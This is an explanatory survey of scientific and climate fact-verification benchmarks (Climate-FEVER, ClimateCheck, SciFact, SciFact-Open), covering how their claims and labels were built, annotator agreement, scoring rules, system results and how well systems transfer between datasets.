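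Annotators sometimes disagreed because their background knowledge differed. One claim is that the "97% consensus on human-caused global warming has been disproven". A retrieved sentence describes a 2019 poll in which 44% of Americans said that human activity contributed significantly to climate change. Diggelmann and colleagues believe that some annotators, but not others, realised that the poll was irrelevant because the 97% refers to climate scientists. The final label for the sentence was REFUTED.

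The wording of the claims also causes disagreement. Of the printed examples, annotators disagreed most about a claim that humans caused "more than 100 per cent" of the past century's warming. Diggelmann and colleagues call the wording incoherent, though it could make sense if natural influences alone would have cooled the planet. Four of the claim's five evidence sentences are labelled as supporting it, but they state only that humans caused most of the warming. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) selected 102 of the 1,535 claims, partly for their clear wording, for annotators to mark the exact words that justify each label.

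### A second look at the labels

Calamai and colleagues checked the labels in the climate datasets by reviewing 503 cases in which the answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, differed from the label. The model was clearly wrong in 44.6% of cases, the label was clearly wrong in 16.6%, and the right answer was debatable in 38.8%. They found mistaken or debatable labels in 96% of the datasets, so Climate-FEVER's problems are not unusual for this field.

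For Climate-FEVER they reviewed 30 disagreements about single sentences:

| Judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 15 |
| The dataset's label was wrong | 12 |
| Debatable | 3 |

Nine of the 12 wrong labels were "not enough information" (NEI) for a sentence that could count as supporting or refuting the claim. The rule for ties would produce this kind of error.

Labelling errors accounted for 12 of the 30 sampled cases, but the dataset's error rate is lower than that because the sample contains only cases where the model disagreed with the label. The model disagreed with 286 of the 770 labels in the test set. If the 30 cases are typical, about 114 labels, or 15% of the test set, are wrong. Because the sample is small, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 21%, and it excludes labels that the model and the annotators both got wrong. FEVER's creators reviewed its labels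 and put the error rate at 1.8%.

The 15% depends on the reviewers' judgement, though. They saw both the dataset's label and the model's answer, which may have influenced them. When two of them classified the same errors from several of the datasets, Cohen's kappa was only 0.395. They mostly disagreed about which cases were debatable.

Calamai and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the word "supports". It can mean that a sentence is enough to prove the claim, or that it agrees with the claim and could form part of an argument for it. They examined ten more sentences that the dataset labels SUPPORTED but the model had labelled NEI. All ten agreed with the claim, but none was enough to prove it. They also examined ten that the dataset labels NEI but the model had labelled REFUTED. Eight of these refuted at least part of the claim.

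Annotators had therefore accepted partial evidence in some cases and rejected it in others. The model was also inconsistent, tending to label claims that accept climate change as supported only when the evidence fully proved them, but to label claims that deny it as refuted on partial evidence. Clearer guidelines on which meaning of "supports" applied could have prevented much of this.

The dataset includes each annotator's votes, so Calamai and colleagues could also score the annotators against the final labels. Their text gives an average macro-F1 of 60% on sentences, with a range of 54% to 69%, but their results table gives 68% on sentences and 60% on whole claims. These scores are inflated because the annotators' own votes helped decide the labels. A system that scored 90% on Climate-FEVER would reproduce the final labels much better than the annotators did, and might have learned the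 dataset's quirks as well as the task.

### Repeated sentences and shared claims

Wikipedia has a limited number of articles about climate change, so the program often retrieved the same sentence for different claims. Calamai and colleagues counted 3,473 duplicate sentences among the 7,675 pairs. Repetition is natural in this task, but it makes the dataset less varied than its size suggests.

A more serious problem arose because Climate-FEVER has no official training and test sets, so other researchers divided the data themselves. ClimaBench, a 2023 collection of climate datasets, split it by claim-sentence pair, so the same claim can appear in both sets with different sentences. A model can then learn during training that a claim tends to have supporting evidence, and use this in the test. DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, had a macro-F1 of 59.9% on a split of this kind, but 51.3% when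 Calamai and colleagues kept all sentences for a claim in the same set.

### ClimateCheck

A newer dataset, ClimateCheck, takes its evidence from research papers instead of Wikipedia. *The ClimateCheck Dataset* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) links claims in the style of social media posts to scientific abstracts. The corpus covers 394,269 publications in climate and environmental science, about 76 times as many as SciFact's.

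ClimateCheck's claims are less natural than Climate-FEVER's. Some are real and others automatically generated, according to the organisers' announcement, SDP 2025's *ClimateCheck* (2025). According to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), the organisers took claims from existing collections, kept those that could be checked scientifically, and rewrote them as tweets that each make a single statement. The rewriting loses some of the original wording but avoids claims with several parts, such as the one about the IPCC.

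The first shared task, in 2025, had 435 claims and ten submissions. A second followed in January and February 2026. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) report adding 523 claims to the training set, bringing the total to 958 claims and 4,927 claim-abstract pairs. The test set stayed the same.

| Label of the pair | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | 1,399 | 749 |
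| REFUTED | 451 | 266 |
| NEI | 1,173 | 889 |
| Total | 3,023 | 1,904 |

Cohen's kappa for ClimateCheck's training set is 0.73, close to SciFact's 0.75 and far above the agreement in Climate-FEVER. Simpler claims probably helped, as did using the same five annotators and guidelines for both editions. ClimateCheck also avoids the problem of combining labels, because it labels each pair and never gives a verdict on the whole claim. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that real verdicts may depend on several papers that disagree.

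In 2026, a system had to return five abstracts for each claim and label each one. Its score for the verdicts was

score = F1 of the labels + recall of the evidence in the top five

The F1 score covers only abstracts that annotators judged. Without the second term, a system could score well by finding a few easy abstracts and labelling them correctly.

| System | Recall in the top five | F1 of the labels | Score |
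|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateSense, 2026 | 44.3% | 74.0% | 1.183 |
| Ant Bridge, winner in 2025 | 45.1% | 72.5% | 1.176 |
| Baseline, 2026 | 40.3% | 67.9% | 1.082 |
| DFKI-IML, 2026 | 35.2% | 62.0% | 0.972 |

ClimateSense found abstracts with BM25 and five trained ranking models, then used an open-weights OpenAI model, with no training on the task, to choose the labels. It followed Ant Bridge's search method and had nearly three times as much training data available, but its recall was slightly lower. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the details of training mattered more than the amount of data.

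The recall figures understate how well retrieval works. Test claims with any evidence have about six supporting or refuting abstracts each, so even a perfect list of five would miss some.

REFUTED was the hardest label for every system the organisers analysed. Systems recognised between 5% and 68% of the refuting abstracts. DFKI-IML labelled 39% of these abstracts SUPPORTED, the most harmful mistake for a fact-checking tool because it presents evidence against a false claim as evidence for it. Systems also tended to label weak evidence SUPPORTED, as ClimateSense did for 27% of the NEI abstracts and DFKI-IML for 48%.

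Part of the F1 may come from the wording of the claims. Usmanova and colleagues found that a model given only ClimateCheck's claims had a macro-F1 of 60.7%, compared with 32.8% for random guessing.

### Abstracts that nobody judged

Annotators could judge only a small fraction of the almost 400,000 abstracts for each claim. A system may therefore return good evidence and get no credit, as in FEVER. To estimate the effect, Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the unjudged abstracts automatically with a version of Ev2R, the method used in AVeriTeC in 2025. It compares each unjudged abstract with the most similar judged one and uses a trained model to predict whether both would have the same label.

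The team with the lowest recall, 9.4%, scored highest on this measure, at 0.672, while the other systems scored between 0.554 and 0.606. On average, annotators had not judged four of the five abstracts the team returned. Abu Ahmad and colleagues take this as a sign that the official measure penalized the team for finding evidence that was different rather than bad.

The comparison favours that team, however. The method keeps only the best unjudged abstract for each claim, and that team had about four to choose from, while the others had about two. The best of four will usually score higher than the best of two, even if the abstracts are no better on average. Official recall probably underrates unusual search methods, but these scores are not enough to determine by how much.

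### Claims that abstracts cannot refute

The 2026 organisers also labelled every claim with any climate denial arguments it contains. These arguments fall into five groups, one of which is that the effects of climate change are not bad. Most claims (71.5%) contain none.

Only the baseline and ClimateSense took part in both this task and the verification task, so the organisers used those two to test whether the type of argument affects the verdict. The systems found evidence about equally well for every type. They were best at recognising refuting abstracts for claims that the effects of climate change are not bad, and worst for claims that climate solutions will not work or that climate science is unreliable.

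Abu Ahmad and colleagues argue that better systems cannot easily fix this. Claims about solutions often depend on values or economics, which a climate paper may not address. Someone who calls climate science unreliable has already rejected the source of the evidence. The researchers suggest identifying the type of argument first and sending such claims to a person.

Their argument is stronger for sweeping attacks than for specific accusations. One test claim says that NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has adjusted temperature records to make the past look colder and recent years warmer. The claim questions scientists' honesty, but a study of how NOAA corrects its records could test it, and annotators had found relevant abstracts in the corpus. It was the only test claim for which no system retrieved any of the recorded evidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suspect the abstracts were worded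 differently from the claim, which would make this a failure of search rather than a limit on what abstracts can refute.

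## How does SciFact differ from FEVER?

SciFact's claims come from research papers, and systems check them against the abstracts of other papers instead of Wikipedia. Wadden and colleagues meant the dataset to help researchers make sense of findings, not to counter misinformation. Since checking the claims takes some knowledge of biology, most of the annotators were life science students. Unlike in FEVER, systems label abstracts rather than claims and earn nothing for correctly finding no evidence.

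### From citation to claim

Scientific papers often contain citances, sentences that state a finding and cite the papers that reported it. One citance in SciFact proposes studying a signalling pathway in fat tissue "given the major role that IL-6 signaling plays" in atherosclerotic CVD, and cites two papers for that role. An annotator turned it into the claim "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease." The annotator left out the proposal, which the cited papers do not address, and spelled out "CVD".

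Annotators wrote up to three claims per citance. Each claim had to state a finding about one aspect of a scientific entity or process, in a form that a single source could verify. "The R0 of the novel coronavirus is 2.5" meets this standard. A statement that the government should make people stand six feet apart does not, because it is an opinion. A claim that virus droplets can travel six feet and stay in the air for three hours must be split into two.

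SciFact's claim writers saw the sentence that cited a paper and the text around it, but not the cited paper's abstract. Their claims therefore take their wording from another scientist's summary of the finding. FEVER's writers started from a Wikipedia sentence that often became the evidence for their claim, so the two could easily share words. For the SciFact claim "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies", the evidence is that feeding the drug to "adult Drosophila produces life span extension". A system has to link *Drosophila* to fruit flies and treat a longer life as a sign of slower ageing.

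Papers usually support the statements that cite them, so this procedure produces very few false claims. To obtain refuted claims, an expert in language technology wrote negations of existing ones. Most reverse the direction of an effect. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" becomes "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia." The expert skipped claims that they could negate only by adding a word like "not".

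### A corpus kept small on purpose

To build the corpus, Wadden and colleagues sampled papers with at least ten citations from well-regarded journals, including *Nature*, *Cell*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*, and looked for sentences that cited them, called citances. If a citance also cited other papers, the team added those too, for a total of 741 cited papers. Most of the other abstracts in the corpus are distractors. For each citance, the team took five papers that the same article cites in a different paragraph. These tend to be on similar topics, so a system can't rule them out by subject alone.

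SciFact uses 5,183 abstracts instead of a collection of millions of papers because many findings appear in more than one paper. Annotators read only the cited papers, so in a larger collection a system could find the same result elsewhere and lose credit for a correct answer. FEVER has the same problem with evidence that its annotators overlooked. SciFact's distractors reduce this risk because the researchers who wrote the citance knew of these papers and chose not to cite them for that statement. This makes the scores more reliable, but searching so few abstracts is much easier than searching the medical literature.

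### Labels for pairs

Someone other than the claim's writer read each abstract cited for the claim and labelled each claim-abstract pair SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOINFO. The label records only what that abstract implies about the claim, so two abstracts can correctly receive opposite labels for the same claim. An overall verdict would require a systematic review.

That never happens in SciFact itself. Of the 1,409 claims, 1,278 have only one cited abstract, and none has abstracts with opposite labels. The team could therefore also count one label per claim:

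| Set | SUPPORTED | REFUTED | NOINFO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 332 | 173 | 304 | 809 |
| Development | 124 | 64 | 112 | 300 |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| All | 556 | 337 | 516 | 1,409 |

SciFact's annotators found evidence in 63% of the cited abstracts. For many of the others, the evidence may be in the body of the paper, since another scientist cited the paper for that finding. A NOINFO label is therefore a weak sign that evidence is lacking.

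For the other two labels, annotators also marked every rationale, a minimal set of sentences that justifies the label when read in the context of the abstract. An abstract can have several alternative rationales, and about 94% of rationales consist of a single sentence.

A second annotator independently labelled 232 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for the labels and 0.71 for the rationales, with each sentence counted as either part of a rationale or not.

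### How the scores work

A system receives a claim and the corpus. It returns the abstracts it selects as evidence, a label for each, and the sentences that justify the label. The abstract-level score counts a returned abstract as correct if it is gold evidence for the claim, its label is right, and the returned sentences (three at most) include a complete rationale. The scoring program then calculates precision, recall and F1 over all abstracts. A looser version of the score ignores the sentences.

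The sentence-level score counts individual sentences. A sentence is correct if it belongs to a rationale and the system also returned the rest of that rationale and labeled the abstract correctly.

Suppose an abstract has two gold rationales, one consisting of sentence 2 and the other of sentences 4 and 5. A system that gives the right label would score as follows:

| Sentences returned | Abstract correct? | Sentence precision | Sentence recall | Sentence F1 |
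|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No | 0/1 | 0/3 | 0 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | Yes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |

In the top row, sentence 2 is a complete rationale, so the abstract counts as correct. Sentence 4 doesn't count without sentence 5, so only one of the two returned sentences is correct, and the system has found one of the three gold sentences. A system that returns only sentence 2 has fully justified its label, but its recall is still 1/3 because this score counts the sentences in every alternative rationale, while the FEVER score requires only one complete evidence set.

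SciFact also scores claims that lack evidence differently. In FEVER, a program that labels every claim NotEnoughInfo (NEI) scores 33.33%. The equivalent program in SciFact returns no abstracts and has an F1 of zero. A SciFact system gets no credit for correctly returning nothing on a NOINFO claim, and any abstract it returns for one lowers its precision.

### The VeriSci baseline

Wadden and colleagues' own system, VeriSci, uses TF-IDF to find the three abstracts closest to the claim in wording. One RoBERTa model then selects rationale sentences, and another, trained on FEVER before SciFact, chooses a label from those sentences alone. The team also tested the later steps separately by giving the system correct answers for the earlier ones:

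| What VeriSci receives | Abstract-level F1, label and rationale | Sentence-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and the corpus | 46.5 | 39.5 |
| The claim and the right abstracts | 72.7 | 60.6 |
| The claim, the right abstracts and their rationales | 83.3 | 79.9 |

When VeriSci labeled the right abstract correctly, it had usually also found a proper rationale. Given the right abstracts, it reached an abstract-level F1 of 74.7 when scoring ignored the rationale sentences, only two points higher than when scoring included them.

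The team then looked at cases where VeriSci retrieved the right abstract but missed the rationale or chose the wrong label. They found that it lacked background knowledge, did not identify whether a quantity rose or fell, misread statistics, failed to reason about cause and effect, and could not use context from outside the rationale sentence.

One of the statistical cases is the claim "Bariatric surgery improves resolution of diabetes," which the abstract supports. The evidence is a strong association between the surgery and the resolution of type 2 diabetes, with a hazard ratio of 9.29 and a 95% confidence interval from 6.84 to 12.62. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups. Medical papers often use it for deaths, where a high value for the treated group is bad, but here the event is recovery, so a value above 1 favours surgery. Because the whole interval is above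 1, the association is unlikely to be due to chance.

Another claim is that major vault protein (MVP) "functions to decrease tumor aggression". The evidence reports that removing the protein, in a knockout experiment, inhibited the tumour's progression. This implies that MVP helps tumours progress, so the abstract refutes the claim. A system that matches words is likely to answer SUPPORTED, because both texts mention the protein and a reduction in tumour growth.

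The team also tried VeriSci on 36 claims about COVID-19 written by a medical student. An annotator judged its response plausible for 23 of them, but the standard was low. VeriSci only had to return at least one abstract, with a reasonable label and rationale for at least half of those it returned. For a claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had shown good results against coronavirus, it returned one abstract in support and one against, a conflict that never occurs in the original dataset.

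### The SCIVER competition

Other teams improved on VeriSci within months. *Overview and Insights from the SciVer Shared Task on Scientific Claim Verification* (Wadden and Lo, 2021) describes a competition on SciFact that drew 11 teams. VerT5erini, from the University of Waterloo, had the best sentence-level F1 at 63.4, almost 24 points above VeriSci. ParagraphJoint had a higher abstract-level F1, at 67.2 to VerT5erini's 67.0.

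VerT5erini kept most of VeriSci's design but replaced RoBERTa, which has 355 million parameters, with a version of the language model T5 that has 3 billion. When both models received the gold evidence, label F1 rose from 80.2 with RoBERTa to 88.2 with T5. VerT5erini also added a neural model to reorder the search results, which raised recall among the top three abstracts from 69.4% to 86.6%.

SciFact has so few training claims that adding a few hundred can improve a system. After choosing its settings, the Waterloo team trained on the 300 development claims as well as the 809 training claims, and its sentence-level F1 rose from 58.8 to 63.4. FEVER has 145,449 training claims, so 300 more would hardly matter.

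ParagraphJoint came close with a model about a tenth of the size. Its team trained it with many irrelevant abstracts that shared words with the relevant ones, which taught it to reject abstracts that were merely on the right topic. It also used the whole abstract to choose sentences, instead of scoring each sentence separately. In the team's own tests with the right abstracts supplied, this raised the F1 for evidence selection from 65.3 to between 68.8 and 71.7.

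### Reading the whole abstract

All the SCIVER systems with a published description chose the sentences first and then the label. But the chosen sentences may mean little out of context. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from another dataset, the claim "Ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms". The rationale, that there is "no supporting evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen", refutes the claim only if the reader knows that the abstract is about COVID-19, which the rationale does not mention.

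MultiVerS predicts the label from the claim, title and full abstract together, then picks sentences to match the label. VeriSci's developers tried labelling from whole abstracts in 2020 but got poor results, probably because the model could not locate the relevant part. MultiVerS learns to label and to select sentences at the same time, which may have solved that problem.

MultiVerS reached a sentence-level F1 of 67.2 on SciFact. A two-step version with the same underlying language model reached 66.2, so processing the abstract as a whole accounts for little of the improvement over earlier systems. The ability to process long texts mattered more. MultiVerS uses Longformer, a model built for long inputs, and replacing it with RoBERTa lowered the score to 62.3. RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens, and 27% of SciFact's combined claims and abstracts are longer than that.

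The team also had an annotator examine 128 claim-abstract pairs from the test set. In 82 of them the rationale was enough by itself, and in 46 it made sense only with the rest of the abstract. The team compared three versions on the two groups, scoring only the labels and supplying the right abstracts:

| Version | F1, rationale enough by itself | F1, context needed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the whole abstract | 84.5 | 72.7 |
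| Labels from rationales, in training and testing | 90.7 | 70.0 |
| Trained on whole abstracts, tested with rationales only | 68.7 | 23.1 |

The version trained on whole abstracts rarely gave a verdict when it received only a rationale that needed context, which was correct because those sentences did not settle the claim. The version trained on rationales gave a verdict far more often and was usually correct, but Wadden and colleagues conclude that it had learned to decide on insufficient evidence. The 68.7 in the last row shows that part of the drop came from unfamiliar input, since those rationales were sufficient. But the two-step version's good score came partly from guessing, which neither of SciFact's measures detects.

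The same study estimated human performance by scoring one expert's answers against another's on 151 pairs. With the abstracts supplied, the expert had an abstract-level F1 of 89.1 and MultiVerS had 80.9. At the sentence level, MultiVerS scored higher than the expert, 75.0 to 67.4. Experts mostly agree on whether an abstract supports a claim, but they agree less on which sentences show it best. A system trained on SciFact can learn the annotators' habits in choosing sentences, so its higher sentence-level score is not evidence of better understanding.

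### The best results so far

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ran a public leaderboard for the hidden test set. The entry with the highest sentence-level F1 on Ai2's *SciFact* page is "+VeriRel(N5)Top5", from October 2024.

| System | Submitted | Sentence-level F1 | Abstract-level F1, label and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSci | January 2021 | 39.5 | 46.5 |
| ParagraphJoint | January 2021 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
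| VerT5erini | February 2021 | 63.4 | 67.0 |
| MultiVerS | June 2021 | 67.2 | 71.1 |
| +VeriRel(N5)Top5 | October 2024 | 67.7 | 71.5 |

Progress on this test practically stopped in June 2021. The published precision and recall imply that the test set has 370 gold sentences. MultiVerS returned 368 sentences, 248 of them gold, while the 2024 entry returned 360, 247 of them gold. The 2024 entry ranks higher only because it returned eight fewer sentences.

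Ai2 announced on the page for *SciTail*, another of its benchmarks, that its leaderboards would close to new entries at the end of April 2025. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) reports that SciFact's test labels were still not public in November 2026. Newer systems therefore have no official score, and their results come from other subsets of the data.

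Some of those results look much better. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues cite a weighted F1 of 88% for the DeBERTa model on part of a processed version of SciFact. That score measures only whether the model chose the right label, whereas leaderboard entries also had to find the abstracts and return the right sentences. Their own best macro-F1, 0.79, is for a mixture of SciFact and a dataset of clinical claims, with all of SciFact's NOINFO claims removed.

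MultiVerS was still the strongest supervised model in *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (Jafari and Allan, 2024). Jafari and Allan had a language model restate the evidence as short facts and trained MultiVerS with these facts as additional input. Its F1 on SciFact was 70.4 both with and without them.

### Half a million abstracts

*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) tested systems built for SciFact on a corpus almost a hundred times larger. It kept 279 of the test claims and expanded the corpus to 500,000 abstracts by sampling at random from about 6.5 million articles in biology and medicine. Unlike SciFact, it did not restrict the sample to prominent journals.

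With 279 claims and 500,000 abstracts there are about 140 million pairs, far too many for people to label. The team used pooling, a method from competitions between search engines, in which people judge only what the competing systems consider most promising:

1. A search system retrieved 50 abstracts for each claim.
2. Four verification systems judged all of these pairs, and the team took the 250 that each system was most confident contained evidence.
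3. After removing overlaps, 732 pairs remained. An annotator with a biology background judged each one, and a second annotator checked every label that an abstract might contain evidence.

Annotators found evidence in 251 of the pairs, more than doubling the 209 already known for these claims. Pairs that nobody judged count as NOINFO. Pooling would have found 171 (82%) of the 209 known pairs, so it probably missed some new evidence too.

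For the F1 scores below, a prediction needs the right abstract and label but no rationale. The second column gives the number of irrelevant abstracts per relevant one in each system's training data.

| System | Irrelevant abstracts in training | F1, SciFact | Precision, SciFact-Open | Recall, SciFact-Open | F1, SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 68.2 | 25.0% | 67.2% | 36.4 |
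| ParagraphJoint | 10 | 69.1 | 54.7% | 46.5% | 50.3 |
| MultiVerS | 20 | 72.5 | 73.6% | 40.7% | 52.4 |
| MultiVerS, retrained | 10 | 67.6 | 49.6% | 53.0% | 51.3 |
| ARSJoint | 12 | 71.2 | 46.1% | 37.6% | 41.4 |

Every system scored at least 16 points lower on the large corpus than on the small one. The systems had performed similarly on the small corpus, but on the large one VerT5erini returned many irrelevant abstracts and MultiVerS missed most of the evidence. The number of irrelevant abstracts used in training mattered more than the system's design. When trained with 10 instead of 20, MultiVerS behaved much like ParagraphJoint.

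Incomplete labelling explains some of the loss. Judging by its precision and recall, VerT5erini returned about 1,240 abstracts as evidence, more than the 732 in the pool, so some were counted as wrong without anyone having read them. Most of these probably were wrong, because when annotators extended the pool from each system's top 200 predictions to its top 250, they read up to 200 more pairs and found evidence in only 24.

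Pooling also favours the four systems that contributed to it. When the team removed the evidence that only ParagraphJoint had found, ParagraphJoint's F1 fell from 50.3 to 42.3, about the same as the score of ARSJoint, which had not contributed. MultiVerS lost less than one point in the same test. A fair comparison with a new system would use these lower figures.

The extra evidence was unevenly spread. Half of all evidence pairs belong to 34 claims, most of them short and about familiar subjects. For example, "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors" has 19 evidence abstracts. MultiVerS, the best system overall, found only 22.5% of the evidence for the well-studied claims, compared with 58.4% for the others.

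### Conflicting evidence

In SciFact-Open, 81 claims have at least two evidence abstracts, and 16 of these claims (20%) have both supporting and refuting abstracts. Many of these conflicts arise because the studies are about different things. For example, most of the evidence on the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer refutes it, but one abstract reports a lower risk of thyroid cancer and counts as support.

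Annotators compared the scope of claim and evidence in 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 91 (44%). In 53 of these, the evidence was narrower than the claim, as in the thyroid example. Under the labelling rules, which are based on FEVER's, annotators label a claim SUPPORTED if a study supports a special case of it, but NOINFO if the study refutes a special case. They therefore treat "alcohol reduces the risk of cancer" as if it meant "alcohol reduces the risk of at least one cancer".

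Few readers would take the claim that way, and the rule creates some of the conflicts. Another of the 16 claims is that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals. One abstract supports it because women with gynaecological cancer survived longer at teaching hospitals, while another finds that teaching status alone makes no marked difference to patients overall. Both findings can be true, and the conflict would disappear if the claim had to hold for care in general, because the cancer study would not be enough to support it.

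Wadden and colleagues suggest that a system should also rewrite the claim to fit each abstract, for example by limiting it to gynaecological cancer care. The reader would then learn under which conditions the claim holds, which Climate-FEVER's DISPUTED label can't show.

### Limits of the dataset

SciFact's test set is small enough for chance to affect the rankings. Across 10,000 random resamples of its 300 claims, VeriSci's F1 had a standard deviation of about three points. A single score is therefore uncertain by roughly six points in either direction, which is more than the gap between VerT5erini and the best entry on the leaderboard. Comparing two systems on the same claims is more precise, but differences of a point or less still mean little.

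SciFact's claims are also all biomedical, and other sciences may present evidence in other forms. *Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) lists a computer science dataset in which systems must check claims against tables, and introduces 8,400 claims about materials science drawn from the full text of papers.

SciFact's refuted claims are mostly reversals of true ones. Real errors can be subtler, such as extending a result from one cancer to all cancers. The refuted claims in HealthVer, a dataset about COVID-19, come from text found online. In Jafari and Allan's tests, MultiVerS had an F1 of 60.6 on HealthVer, ten points lower than on SciFact. But HealthVer's claims are also more complex, so the difference may have little to do with where the false claims came from.

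Finally, SciFact uses only abstracts. Its creators argued that abstracts are quicker to annotate and contain the evidence in most cases. They also pointed to poor agreement in annotating full papers: in an earlier project, experts who marked the passages a citation referred to agreed only 21.7% of the time. But abstracts leave out much of what a paper reports. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) tested language models on another dataset of citations and found that most did better with access to the full text. The best system searched the full text only when the abstract did not settle the claim.

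## Does a system trained on one benchmark work on another?

A system trained on one benchmark usually works only partly on another. Models trained on FEVER can often tell whether a passage supports or refutes a claim about medicine or the climate, but they are much worse at recognising when it does neither. The three datasets differ in most of the ways that could affect how well a system transfers. The claim lengths in this table come from *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023), the most detailed study of transfer between fact-verification datasets.

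| | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of claims | Annotators wrote them from Wikipedia sentences | Websites that discuss climate change | Annotators rewrote citances, and an expert negated some of the results |
| Average claim length | 9.4 tokens | 22.8 tokens | 13.8 tokens |
| Corpus | Introductions of Wikipedia pages | Full Wikipedia articles | 5,183 abstracts of research papers |
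| Unit of evidence | One or more sentences that together settle the claim | Five sentences, each with its own label | An abstract, with the sentences that justify the label |
| Labels | SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NEI for each claim | The same three for each sentence, plus DISPUTED for whole claims | SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOINFO for each pair of claim and abstract |
| Score | FEVER score | Accuracy or F1 of the labels, depending on the study | F1 over abstracts and over sentences |

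### Three meanings of "not enough information"

In FEVER, an NEI label means that Wikipedia as a whole does not have enough information to support or refute the claim. In Climate-FEVER it means that five particular sentences do not, and in SciFact that one particular abstract does not. The same claim can therefore be SUPPORTED under FEVER's rules and NEI under Climate-FEVER's.

A verdict model learns to predict "not enough info" (NEI) only from the text that researchers pair with NEI claims in training. For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues used random sentences or sentences from the closest page, while Pan and colleagues used sentences that Papelo's 2018 system had retrieved. For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues used the sentences in the cited abstract whose wording was most similar to the claim.

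Some researchers supply no text at all for NOINFO claims. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) converted SciFact to a format with one field for the claim and one for the annotated evidence. SciFact has no annotated evidence for NOINFO claims, so the evidence field was blank for all 243 of them in the training data and filled for every other claim. Four models trained on this version had a perfect F1 on NOINFO in SciFact. On HealthVer, the COVID-19 dataset, their F1 on the equivalent label, NEI, was between 0.3% and 27.5%. HealthVer's NEI claims come with relevant but inconclusive passages. The models' macro-F1 over all labels fell from 86–88% on SciFact to 32–44% on HealthVer.

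Transfer in the other direction sometimes worked much better. Mistral-7B, trained on 1,008 HealthVer examples, had a macro-F1 of 65.2% on HealthVer and 69.3% on SciFact. Kumar concludes that the structure of the training data caused the collapse, not a change of subject or a lack of data. The blank fields clearly explain the failure on NEI, but the rest of the argument is weaker. The SciFact test also had blank fields, which make its NOINFO claims easy to recognise, so the two directions were not equally hard. Qwen2.5-3B scored only 37.9% on SciFact after the same HealthVer training. The blank fields also come from the conversion, since Wadden and colleagues had filled them with text from the abstracts.

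### From FEVER to Climate-FEVER

Diggelmann and colleagues trained the language model ALBERT on FEVER, giving it five retrieved sentences and their page titles for each claim. It labelled 77.7% of FEVER's development claims correctly, but only 38.8% of the 1,382 undisputed claims in Climate-FEVER.

They describe the second figure as "only slightly better than chance classification", which is true if chance means picking one of three labels at random. But 655 of the 1,382 claims are SUPPORTED, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 47.4% of the time. The model beats that program on macro-F1, 36.1% to 21.4%, though random guessing would get about 32%.

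The paper's two tables of results by label contradict each other. In one, the model recognises 75.1% of the SUPPORTED claims and 10.5% of the NEI claims, while in the other these figures are the other way round. The first table also lists 474 SUPPORTED and 655 NEI claims, the reverse of the numbers in the text, so someone must have swapped two of its rows. The text agrees with the second table:

| Correct label | Model answered SUPPORTED | Model answered REFUTED | Model answered NEI |
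|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED (655 claims) | 10.5% | 9.2% | 80.3% |
| REFUTED (253 claims) | 3.2% | 43.9% | 53.0% |
| NEI (474 claims) | 2.3% | 22.6% | 75.1% |

The model answered NEI for about 74% of all Climate-FEVER claims. On FEVER, it gave that answer for only 9.5% of the SUPPORTED claims. Of the Climate-FEVER claims labelled SUPPORTED or REFUTED, it gave one of those two answers for 248 and was right on about 180 of them, or 73%. Most of its errors on claims with these labels were NEI answers.

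Diggelmann and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the difference between real and artificial claims. The pattern of errors suggests that labelling rules also mattered. A model that had learned FEVER's cautious labelling rule would answer NEI when the evidence covers only part of a claim, as with the SUPPORTED claim about Greenland's ice and flooded cities. The experiment can't show how much of the result comes from Climate-FEVER's looser standard and how much from its longer, more complicated claims.

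### From FEVER to SciFact

Wadden and colleagues tested the two trained parts of their system separately. Both parts used RoBERTa and received the correct abstracts. The comparison included UKP Snopes, a dataset based on the fact-checking website Snopes.

| Training data | Sentence selection, F1 | Verdict, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 48.4% | 67.6% |
| UKP Snopes | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| SciFact | 72.1% | 75.7% |
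| FEVER, then SciFact | 69.7% | 81.9% |

Training on SciFact's 809 claims produced better verdicts than training on FEVER's 145,449, but training on both was best. To see what FEVER added, Wadden and colleagues examined 44 claim-evidence pairs that the model labelled correctly only if it was trained on FEVER first. For 36 of them, the model trained on SciFact alone predicted NOINFO. Training on FEVER seemed to help the model recognise general expressions of support, such as "is associated with" and "has an important role in".

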